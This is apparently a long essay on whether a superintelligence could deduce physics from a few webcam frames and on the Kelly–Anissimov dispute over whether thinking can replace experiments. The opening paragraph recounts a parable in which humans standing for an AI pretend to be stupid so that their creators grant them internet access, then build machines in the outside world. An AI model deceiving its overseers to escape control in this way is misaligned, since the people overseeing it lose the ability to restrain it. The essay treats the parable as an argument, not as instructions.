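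Over thousands of years, the humans work out that they live in a simulation and that the pictures come from rather dim aliens outside it. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access and then build machines in the aliens' world by mail order, much as in the protein scenario. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens. The humans stand for the AI, and the aliens for the people who built it.

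Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He wrote that by the third frame of video, general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration" for a superintelligence, perhaps ranking behind Newton's theory. He added that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends. He did not write that it would believe general relativity, let alone confirm it. One LessWrong reader later remembered the essay as making a stronger claim, that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from a single frame.

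The essay still has an audience. Arthur Frost adapted it for an animated video in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the new text.

Observation matters more in the story than in its moral. After years of work on the first picture, the scientists have two theories left, the five-dimensional space and a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. They can't choose between the two by thinking further, and need the first 128 bits of the second picture to do it. After the third picture, they have to make major revisions to the winning theory. Much later, the humans learn a great deal from the aliens' physics papers, which report the results of experiments.

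A reader raised another difficulty in 2008. The scientists in the story had learned about objects, distances and causes from a rich world long before the first star changed, but a mind that had only ever seen the webcam would not have learned these things. Yudkowsky's answer, in the essay itself, was that mathematicians invent structures before anyone needs them, as Bernhard Riemann did when he worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it.

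### Evidence in bits

Some people had objected to Yudkowsky that a finite amount of data can support only a finite number of conclusions. He agreed, but thought they placed the limit far too close to what human scientists achieve. He compared it to the power of a supernova, which is finite but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to withstand.

The limit comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two hypotheses, A and B:

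odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a bag holds a thousand ordinary coins and one with heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin at random. The odds that it is the two-headed coin are 1 to 1,000. Each time it lands heads, the odds double, because the two-headed coin always lands heads and an ordinary one does so half the time. After ten heads in a row, the odds have grown by a factor of 1,024 and are about even. Each doubling is one bit of evidence, so it takes about ten bits to bring odds of 1 to 1,000 up to even.

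An observation with two possible results removes, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. A perfectly efficient mind would therefore need about 30 such observations to pick out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones. A mind that removed only a quarter each time would need 72. Better thinking can more than halve the number of observations needed in this case, but it can't reduce that number below about 30.

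Thirty bits is very little compared with the more than seven million in an ordinary webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour in each. Most of those millions repeat what neighbouring pixels already show, and many have nothing to do with physics. Only the bits that are more probable under one theory than under its rival help to decide between the two.

### Solomonoff's ideal reasoner

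Bayes' rule doesn't supply the odds to start from. For these Yudkowsky relied on a method that Ray Solomonoff had developed in the 1960s, long before Solomonoff calculated how fast a scientific community of machines would grow. In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a computer program that outputs the observations. A program of length L bits gets a starting weight of about

2⁻ᴸ

which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin L times. Every additional bit halves the weight. This turns the old advice to prefer simple explanations into a number: a program 20 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of about a million to one against.

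To predict what comes next, the reasoner keeps every program whose output matches the data so far, adds up the weights of the programs behind each prediction, and favors the prediction with the most weight. Solomonoff proved that if a program generates the data, the method's expected total error stays below a limit that depends on that program's length. If a short program can express the laws of nature, an ideal reasoner should need little data to start predicting well.

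Nobody can build this reasoner. It would have to run programs to find out which ones match the data, and some programs compute forever without producing the next bit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Running more programs for longer can approximate the method, but there is no general way to know how close the approximation is. Even with a time limit on each program, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ programs of 500 bits, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the visible universe.

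Yudkowsky used it to measure how much information the data contain, not as a proposed design. He was willing to bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence wouldn't come close to using all that information.

The ideal also makes it unclear what "consider" means. Solomonoff's reasoner has every program on its list before the first frame arrives, including the one for general relativity, so it never has to think of the theory. Yudkowsky's claim is interesting only if general relativity has enough weight by the third frame to merit attention from a real mind with limited time.

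### Three frames of an apple

Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames. Two positions give a speed, and the third shows whether the speed has changed. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple moves about 11 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If a thousand pixels span about a metre, each pixel covers about a millimetre. An observer who could locate the apple to within half a pixel could calculate its acceleration to within about 10%.

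Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of roughly

GM/(rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the mass and radius of the Earth, and c is the speed of light. This is a little under one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, the two theories therefore disagree by about a nanometre, or a millionth of a pixel.

Bayes' rule gives the value of such a small difference as evidence. If measurements have random errors of typical size s and the theories differ by d, each measurement favours the true theory by an average of

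(d/s)²/(2 ln 2) bits

With an error of one pixel, each frame provides about 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits of evidence. Even if every frame showed the full nanometre of difference, it would take more than 1,400 years of video to collect one bit, which would double the odds. Even this figure is too low, because it assumes that the observer already knows the strength of gravity exactly. The observer would have to estimate gravity from the same fall, and changing that estimate by one part in a billion would hide nearly all of the difference.

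Three frames of a falling apple barely change the odds between Newton's theory and general relativity. If the shortest program for general relativity is 10 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, the odds of general relativity to Newton's theory are about 1 to 1,000, and a careful mind would keep general relativity in reserve. If the program is 100 bits longer, the odds are about 1 to 10³⁰, and the mind would give general relativity almost no weight. Nobody has measured the two lengths, which also depend on the programming language. In Solomonoff's theory, changing the language alters the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. That change could decide the question when the only data is three frames of an apple, though it hardly matters with years of varied data.

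### titotal's objections

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the physicist titotal took the claim in a stronger sense, to mean that a superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames and find general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have meant only that the AI would write the equations down, but objected that a monkey with a typewriter could do that. titotal cared whether the AI could use the knowledge to achieve anything. This concern is sensible, but it means that some of the criticism applies to a claim Yudkowsky did not quite make.

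titotal agreed that the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turned slightly, points near its middle would shift further across the image than points near its edge. An AI could infer that the red patch was a round object in three-dimensional space. But the gains shrink quickly. Frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more than a cheap one.

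Even Newton's theory would be hard to infer from video. It implies that any two apples attract each other, but two apples filmed falling side by side don't visibly get closer. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton. With no other forces acting, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error, but neither distance would be visible. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. titotal also points out that nobody measures this attraction by accident. When Henry Cavendish measured it between lead balls in the 1790s, he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

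To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose an object outside the picture about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. titotal thought an AI that preferred simple explanations would favour others, such as the ground pulling on everything equally or the camera being in an accelerating spaceship.

The spaceship is an unlucky example because it is close to how Einstein began. In 1907 he realised that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration, and he developed general relativity from that idea. An AI that noticed that everything in the picture fell at the same rate, and wondered whether the room itself was accelerating, would be reasoning as Einstein did, though it would still be a long way from his equations. It would also need to see different objects falling together, which one apple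 doesn't show.

The observations that distinguished Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's were astronomical. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice a Newtonian estimate. A theoretical physicist writing in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives Einstein more credit for the starlight than for Mercury, because astronomers had known about Mercury for decades when he explained it, but nobody had measured the bending until the eclipse of 1919.

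Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the theory or the measurement came first. Physicists value predictions because nobody can adjust a theory to fit a result that doesn't exist yet. Solomonoff's method penalizes such adjustments directly, since each one makes the program longer and lowers its starting weight. By that standard, Mercury's orbit was excellent evidence for general relativity, because Einstein adjusted nothing to fit it.

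titotal ended with a trick. The pictures of an apple and some grass in the essay came from computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that had correctly deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

### What the picture might still contain

Several readers replied that the apple's motion was the least informative part of the video. Drops of water on its skin bend the light, and shadows show where the lamp or the Sun is. A mind that worked out how light behaves might reach the theory of electromagnetism, and from there special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, which leaves out gravity. titotal answered that a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and that nobody can reconstruct a full spectrum from them. The reader who had suggested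 using the apple's spectrum agreed that the problem would be much harder without an instrument to record it.

Others argued that the apple's existence is itself evidence about physics, because atoms, chemistry and grass need much richer laws than Newton's. They said a superintelligence could search for short sets of laws that produce a world with apples and cameras. titotal replied that the computer-generated apple had needed no chemistry. But graphics software and a detailed model of one apple may take more bits to write down than the laws of physics. If so, Solomonoff's prior would give a higher probability to a real apple than to a drawn one.

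titotal and one reader also disagreed about which theory is simpler. Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is far easier to compute, so titotal thought it would start well ahead of general relativity. The reader objected that ease of computing is irrelevant, because someone who was sure of general relativity would still use Newton's formulas as a shortcut for a falling apple. To a mind that had spent lifetimes on the mathematics of curved space, Einstein's equation might seem as natural as flat space seems to people. titotal conceded that, for somebody who already knew the rest of the physics of Einstein's day, general relativity may well be the simplest theory that fits, but an AI with three pictures would know none of that physics.

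The most damaging objection to the three-frame claim is that the laws of physics don't produce a webcam image by themselves. A program for general relativity must also specify a planet, a room, a lamp, an apple and a camera. One reader recalled Yudkowsky putting the laws of physics at about 500 bits. Another, defending the claim, guessed that linking the laws to the pixels might take a megabyte, or eight million bits. Three small webcam pictures, compressed in the usual way, might fill 150 kilobytes, so a program that just stored the pictures would be much shorter than one that explained them.

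Universal laws are complex to specify, and that complexity is justified only when they explain many different things. The reader who suggested a megabyte thought that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find them. That is perhaps an hour of footage, which is very little by the standards of human science but thousands of times more than three frames. The reader who had argued that Einstein's theory was simple declined to defend the three-frame claim, and thought that Yudkowsky sometimes made statements far stronger than his larger point required.

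His larger point, that people overlook much of what their data contain, is easier to defend. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, since nobody could visit one. By the 1860s astronomers were identifying the elements in stars from their light. The light had always contained this information, but astronomers could interpret it only after Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had heated known elements in a laboratory and recorded the colours each one gave off.

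### Programs that look for laws

A reader of the 2008 essay asked for a proof of concept that would give a computable approximation of Solomonoff's method three frames of a ball and examine its output. Researchers have since tried easier versions of this test, with far more data.

In April 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program that found laws of motion in recordings of swinging pendulums and other simple devices. The program generated random formulas, kept those that best described quantities that stay constant while the device moves, and combined and altered them to get better ones. BBC Science Focus credits it with learning the conservation of momentum and Newton's second law.

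A LessWrong reader soon cited the program as evidence for the claim about the apple. Another, Silas Barta, objected that the researchers had done most of the work themselves. They had turned the images into positions and speeds, chosen heavy devices so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program to look for constants. He compared this to supplying 89 of the 90 bits in the right answer and admiring a machine for finding the last one. Yudkowsky agreed and called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

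The same issue of *Science* introduced Adam, a robot built by Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth and Cambridge. Adam looked for the genes behind certain enzymes in yeast. The researchers gave it a model of the yeast's chemistry, and it proposed 20 hypotheses, chose the experiments and carried them out with its own laboratory equipment. The results supported 12 of the hypotheses. Adam learned by growing yeast, so its work doesn't support the webcam argument.

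In 2018 researchers at MIT showed a program a ball bouncing in several simulated worlds, and it worked out the laws of each. BBC Science Focus says a program could find Einstein's E = mc² in the same way only if somebody showed it objects that behave relativistically. The data have to show the effect, and webcam video of falling apples shows almost none of it.

One experiment came closer to testing whether good predictions lead to good theories. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted the orbits almost perfectly. They then gave it small new tasks to test whether it relied on the masses, positions and speeds that matter in Newton's theory, and mostly it did not. When they trained it further to predict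 the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The law even changed from one solar system to another, according to Zhang (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* about attempts to test AI on past discoveries.

The network had seen far more than three frames. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, puts the training data at up to 20 billion tokens, the small units that such systems divide their input into. The study also showed that design matters. A transformer with suitable built-in assumptions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also restricted it to the planet's most recent positions, it could no longer trace the whole curve and began to represent forces instead. Much of the credit for the discovery therefore belongs to people who knew what Newton's laws look like, so Barta's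 complaint applies here too. The original failure is evidence about networks trained only to predict. That training doesn't reward short explanations, whereas Solomonoff's method gives them most of the weight at the start.

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) see the whole field as sharing the orbit predictor's weakness. Early programs such as Schmidt and Lipson's produced readable formulas, while the best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold, predict accurately without producing any. Physics mostly developed in the opposite direction, from ancient eclipse tables to Kepler's laws and then to Newton's principles. The paper's table of discoveries by people and by AI has a question mark where an AI's new mathematical framework would go. The paper also notes that the deepest theories have often begun with sparse data, which supports Yudkowsky's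 view that earlier physicists were not held back by a lack of data.

### Models that have read only old books

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would count an AI that succeeded as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one with the full range of human mental abilities.

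This would be much easier than the webcam problem. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable, and a first calculation of how much the Sun bends starlight, which gave half the right value. An AI that had read those papers would need to complete the last four years of his work, which were the hardest, but it would have his starting point.

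In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who also works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models would still fail. He thinks they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deriving consequences, and could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but cannot invent those assumptions. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains, a system that learns by reducing its errors needs errors to work on, and Newton's theory had hardly any. Astronomers had blamed Mercury's odd motion on an unseen planet, Vulcan, and Zahavy expects an AI would have done the same.

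Adding a planet to explain Mercury's orbit was reasonable, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus. The two cases looked alike on paper, and astronomers could tell them apart only by searching the sky. Einstein also had more to work with than Mercury's orbit. In 1889 Loránd Eötvös had shown, to about one part in twenty million, that gravity pulls on objects in proportion to their resistance to being moved. Newton's theory treats this as a coincidence. It also has gravity acting instantly across any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. A reasoner looking for the shortest account of everything known would have had grounds to be dissatisfied with Newton's theory even if its predictions had matched every observation.

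Whether language models can learn to reason like that is an empirical question, and new evidence has appeared since January 2026. In May an AI refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. According to Zhang, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, called the refutation a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

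Several groups have built models for tests like Hassabis's. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. One of its answers was that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. Zhang reports that it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the facts. Hla had also selected the observations that turned out to matter, which took physicists years.

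The largest such model when it appeared was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and legal cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and trained on 54 billion tokens. Its cut-off is close to the date Hassabis suggested, though Luo and colleagues mainly wanted to show that a model trained only on old text can still understand language reasonably well. Their benchmark uses 2,344 events to test the model's knowledge and whether it keeps to its cut-off.

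Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. A library may list a book under 1925 although the copy has a preface from 1960. talkie's makers used a program to remove such texts, but the model still picked up facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. If a model with the same leaks in its training data produced general relativity, nobody could be sure that it had not read about the theory.

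The quality of old text is a problem too. In the team's experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of scanned pages achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Partly for such reasons, historical models are weak. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. When a model this weak fails to discover relativity, the cause may be poor training more than any limit on what a mind could infer from the physics of 1911.

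The strongest models can't take the test because they have read thousands of accounts of general relativity. Physicists have therefore tried them on problems whose answers nobody had published. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 theoretical physics problems and found mistakes in some of the physicists' own solutions. All the problems had definite answers that people could check, so they test how well a model calculates within known theories and give little information about whether it could find a new one.

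Quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, would be a harder test, since nobody knows the answer. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the perseverance behind it. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had caused, and Peter Woit called the proposal a "publicity stunt". It joins string theory, loop quantum gravity and other candidates that physicists have had under direct consideration for decades. As the physicist in Science 2.0 points out, researchers still lack an observation that would show which candidate, if any, is right.

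## Whether thinking can replace experiments: the dispute of 2005 to 2013

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these expectations to a much larger audience than the mailing lists had. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) dated the Singularity to 2045 and predicted that people would reverse ageing and illness, end hunger and poverty, and eventually make even death "a soluble problem". In *Reinventing humanity*, an article making the same argument, he expected about a thousand times as much progress as in the twentieth century.

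Kurzweil was more specific about ageing than the writers of the 1990s. He treated it as several kinds of damage, such as mutations in DNA, the loss of cells and the waste that builds up inside and between them. He was confident because he saw biology as an information technology, whose power doubles at regular intervals. Machines for reading DNA had improved that quickly, but drug development had not. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues calculated that, after inflation, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They partly blamed stricter regulation and the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs.

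Kurzweil also asked whether a civilisation could get round the speed of light. He expected intelligence to spread through the universe at close to that speed if the limit is firm, but he expected a sufficiently intelligent civilisation to find a way round it if one existed, through wormholes or a change in the speed itself. He made a similar argument about creating new universes, which he thought our descendants would probably manage "if there is a way to do this". That is a major condition, because a superintelligence might be very good at finding a loophole in physics but can't affect whether there is one.

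Kurzweil's evidence that the speed of light might change came from a measurement. In 2004, two physicists at Los Alamos re-examined data from a natural nuclear reactor that ran in Gabon about two billion years ago, and concluded that a constant related to the speed of light might have shifted since then by a few parts in a hundred million. Other groups reanalysed the reactor in 2006 and found no sign of a change. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a review of Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had quibbles about faster-than-light travel but noted that the book's main conclusions did not depend on it.

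### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kevin Kelly wrote one of the endorsements at the front of Kurzweil's book. He found its claims plausible in detail but outrageous in their implications, and thought they deserved an equally careful response. He published his response, "Thinkism", on his blog The Technium on 29 September 2008. Max More had made a similar objection ten years earlier, but Kelly named the mistake and reached many more readers.

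Kelly also criticized the Singularity Institute's essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity", to which he linked the story about the parcel of proteins. The institute released the essay in 2002 as one of its two main introductory pieces, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an old Wikipedia article. Kelly objected to its remark that even humans could probably solve certain difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it". He thought this confused intelligence with work, since people with hundreds of years would also build things and see what happened.

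The other introductory piece, which a blogger reposted as *What is the Singularity?* (2010), shows why the institute expected so much from thought. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, so the institute concluded that a millionfold speedup in thinking should be physically possible. A year of thought would then take 31 seconds, and as much thinking as a person could have done since the time of Socrates would take under 22 hours. The institute considered better thinking more important than speed, and pointed out that at most twelve million bytes of genetic information separate people from chimpanzees. But by the institute's estimate, the last real improvement in human intelligence came a hundred thousand years ago. People with modern brains therefore lived for nearly all of that time without discovering cells or atoms,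 partly because they had no microscopes.

Among other examples, Kelly wrote that no amount of thinkism would discover how a cell ages or how its telomeres fall off. Telomeres, the stretches of DNA that protect the ends of chromosomes, are a poor example, because the theory that they shorten came from thinking about an existing experimental result. In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and a colleague had reported that human cells in a dish divide only about fifty times. In 1966 the Russian biologist Alexey Olovnikov was puzzling over this result in a Moscow metro station when a train came in. He pictured the train as the machinery that copies DNA and the track as the DNA, and realised that the machinery could not copy the very end of the DNA. He concluded that chromosomes get shorter each time a cell divides, until the cell stops dividing, and published the theory in 1971.

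In 1990, almost twenty years after Olovnikov published the idea, experimenters confirmed that telomeres shorten as human cells age in the laboratory. He had worked out the mechanism by thinking, but he needed Hayflick's results first. How much this shortening contributes to the ageing of a whole person is still unclear.

Kelly also denied that any intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading the scientific literature. This is surely right about the whole body, though reading can answer some smaller questions. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed that some papers reported thicker blood in people with Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Others reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, but hardly anyone had cited both groups of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three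 years later found that it helped some patients. A machine that had read everything might find thousands of such connections. Each would still need a trial, because many equally plausible ideas do not work.

Kelly's point about nuclear fusion has held up better. He wrote that no AI could produce working fusion in a day by thinking about past experiments. At the time, a laboratory in Livermore, California, was finishing a machine that fires 192 lasers at a tiny fuel capsule. Computer models had indicated that it would soon produce more energy than the lasers delivered, but when the first campaign ended in 2012, the results were far below the predictions. The team reached the goal in December 2022, after ten more years of shots, measurements and design changes.

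The last example was particle physics. Kelly claimed that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter would "know nothing new". That is too strong, since physicists didn't notice until 1982 that quantum states can't be copied, even though this followed from theories they already had. In 1964 Peter Higgs and others predicted a new kind of particle by reasoning alone, and in 2012 physicists found it with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Many theorists had also argued that the collider would reveal heavier partners of the known particles, but none have been found so far. Good physicists had serious arguments for both predictions, and they needed the collider to learn which was right.

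Kelly then imagined people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on the internet on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. People would wait for immortality and personal nanotechnology, which would not come. Slower, unexpected benefits would arrive instead, and people would eventually look back and decide that those had been the Singularity. The prediction about the next day could quickly prove wrong, but the prediction about unexpected benefits is much harder to test, because almost any future contains benefits that nobody predicted.

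### A ten-year project

Both sides accepted that science needs thinking and experiments, so much of the dispute comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which six go on thinking and four on experiments. If the thinking becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes

6/s + 4 years

With s = 1,000, the thinking takes about two days instead of six years. The whole project takes just over four years, which is about 2.5 times faster. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, describes a computer copy of a brain that does more thinking in a second than a person does in 31 years. That is about a billion times human speed, but it would shorten this project by only two more days.

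Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. The limit depends on how much of the project's time goes to thinking, which Kelly suspected might be only a small part of science. If thinking takes a tenth of the time, doing it a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project only 1.1 times. If it takes nine tenths, the project goes almost ten times faster. To finish in a week, as the AI does in the protein scenario, the researchers would also have to run four years of experiments in less than five days, about 300 times faster.

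Kelly's opponents therefore needed to show that intelligence can also reduce the time spent on experiments. Suppose the four years consist of 48 month-long experiments, run one after another. A scientist who chose them better might need only 12, and might run them three at a time. The project would then take a little over four months, almost thirty times less than at the start. In 2008 the sizes of such gains were guesses, but by 2026 researchers had begun to measure how well machines choose experiments.

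Running experiments side by side works best when scientists can plan them all in advance. If there are 4,096 possible explanations, for example, scientists can number them in binary, with twelve digits each, and design twelve yes-or-no experiments that each determine one digit of the right explanation's number. All twelve can run in the same month, and together they identify the right explanation. Real research can rarely be planned this way, because one result often suggests a question that nobody would otherwise have asked. Running experiments side by side also doesn't help if the four years were a single experiment, such as following patients to see who falls ill.

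### The reply to Kelly

The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, answered Kelly at length in *Think Twice* (2013). He accepted that experiments are necessary and that people had needed millions of them to understand chemistry and biology, but he disagreed with Kelly about how many a better mind would need and how quickly it could run them.

On the first point, he listed inventions that people could have made long before they did. The ancient Greeks had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, yet the first famous flight took place in 1783. Greek craftsmen made a machine with about thirty bronze gears around 100 BC, and nobody built another as complicated for some 1,400 years. The balloon is a good example, since it needs little more than cloth and a fire. Anissimov's vaccination example is much weaker. He cited an Indian text from the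 8th century AD on smallpox inoculation but counted from 750 BC, which more than doubles the delay before vaccination. Edward Jenner also needed observation and an experiment to get from inoculation to vaccination. He knew that milkmaids who had caught cowpox seemed safe from smallpox, and he tested the idea on a boy.

Anissimov suggested that a superintelligence might discover a new way of reasoning as powerful as the scientific method, which he traced to Francis Bacon's work in 1620. It might then need much less evidence for each discovery. This is possible, but Bacon advised scientists to argue less from first principles and to observe and experiment more. If one new idea did speed up science in the seventeenth century, that idea was much closer to Kelly's view than to thinkism.

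He gave four ways to get results sooner: make each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many at once, and choose the best ones first. Drug laboratories already had machines that tested 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Anissimov imagined warehouses of such machines running hundreds of millions of experiments at once. This seems feasible for simple chemical tests. But drug companies had been buying screening machines since around 1990, while the number of new drugs per dollar kept falling. The machines quickly show which compounds stick to a protein, whereas many drugs fail later, when doctors give them to patients.

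Anissimov proposed speeding up experiments by making them smaller. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, an AI could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber, and do thousands of experiments in the time of one. The time a fall takes is proportional to the square root of its height, so a fall must be a million times shorter to be a thousand times quicker. The tower is about 56 metres tall, so the grain would fall about 56 thousandths of a millimetre. That is possible, but static electricity and the attraction between surfaces affect a grain of that size far more than a cannonball, and the experimenter would have to rule out their effects. An experiment on ageing is even harder to shrink, because a few cells in a dish don't have arteries or a memory.

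Anissimov had a better answer on ageing. Kelly had assumed that people must understand how cells age before they can do anything about it, but Anissimov pointed out that repairing the damage faster than it builds up might be enough. Medicine has often treated diseases before understanding them. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind cured two sailors of scurvy with oranges and lemons, long before anyone knew about vitamin C. But he found this cure by comparing six treatments on twelve sick sailors. A repair that nobody fully understands needs more testing, because no good theory can predict its side effects.

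Testing a treatment for ageing is also slow even in animals. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, and running a thousand trials at once does not shorten any of them. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin made mice live longer. They had planned to start giving it to young mice, but getting it into the food in a stable form took so long that the mice were already 600 days old. The drug still worked, and because of the delay the researchers learned sooner than they otherwise would have that a drug could extend the lives of elderly mice.

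Anissimov also argued from history that determined people can speed up research despite the slow parts. By his estimate, innovation ran three to four times faster during the Second World War, which produced nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. He thought an AI could likewise speed up research by spending more money, copying itself and working without getting tired. The war is good evidence that research can go much faster, but not that thinking caused the speedup. Most of the money for the atomic bomb went on enormous plants for enriching uranium and producing plutonium, and at its height the project employed about 130,000 people, many of them construction workers.

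Finally, he wrote that human "calendar time" would mean no more to a superintelligence than squirrel time means to a person. People achieve far more in a year than squirrels can, but a biologist who wants to know whether a drug makes squirrels live longer still has to wait for the squirrels to grow old.

Anissimov wrongly thought Kelly expected vastly faster minds to make almost no difference to science, a view he found absurd. Kelly had written that a superintelligence would certainly accelerate science and would ask questions that no person would think of, and he denied only that discoveries would be instant. Anissimov was less consistent about his own forecast. He wrote that nobody could be confident either way about indefinite lifespans, and offered 10 percent as an example of a starting estimate. By the end of the essay he was predicting that success would probably end disease, war and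 "suffering of all kinds".

### What simulations can teach

Anissimov expected simulations to replace much of today's experimentation. A superintelligence would verify a model once in the real world, then run it millions of times faster than the process it represents. He compared this with designing a bridge, where engineers can rely mostly on calculation because earlier engineers have tested the principles.

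Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, had criticised this hope in January 2011. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, in which a program generates many designs, scores each one and combines the best. To score a design, the program needs a simulation of the world in which it will work. Szabo argued that such methods can learn about reality only to the extent that the simulation is accurate, and that simulations of most things are woefully incomplete. By his count, the computer scientist John Koza had used these methods to produce about twenty useful inventions in about twenty years, mostly in electronics, where circuits are easy to simulate. Szabo therefore expected rapid progress in subjects that are easy to simulate, slow progress in the rest, and no sudden explosion.

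A simulation can still reveal much that its makers did not know. In 2017 the program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played against itself for hours and found strategies that surprised grandmasters. These followed from the rules, but no person had worked them out. If the program had been given the wrong rules, those games could not have revealed the error, and it would have had to play a real opponent to discover it. Similarly, the fusion researchers at Livermore had models that helped them design their machine, but they learned that the models had left something out only when they fired the lasers.

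Yudkowsky defended a stronger view in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*. Nobody had built Drexler's machines, but his designs relied on standard physics. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who says they can't work must be inventing new physics. This is a fair reply to people who call an idea unscientific merely because nobody has tested it. But a critic can accept standard physics and still doubt the calculations, because physicists almost never solve the equations exactly for more than a few particles and have to use approximations. For example, the Nanofactory Collaboration's two simulations of its germanium tool relied on the same laws of physics and gave contradictory results.

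### Could an AI skip the testing?

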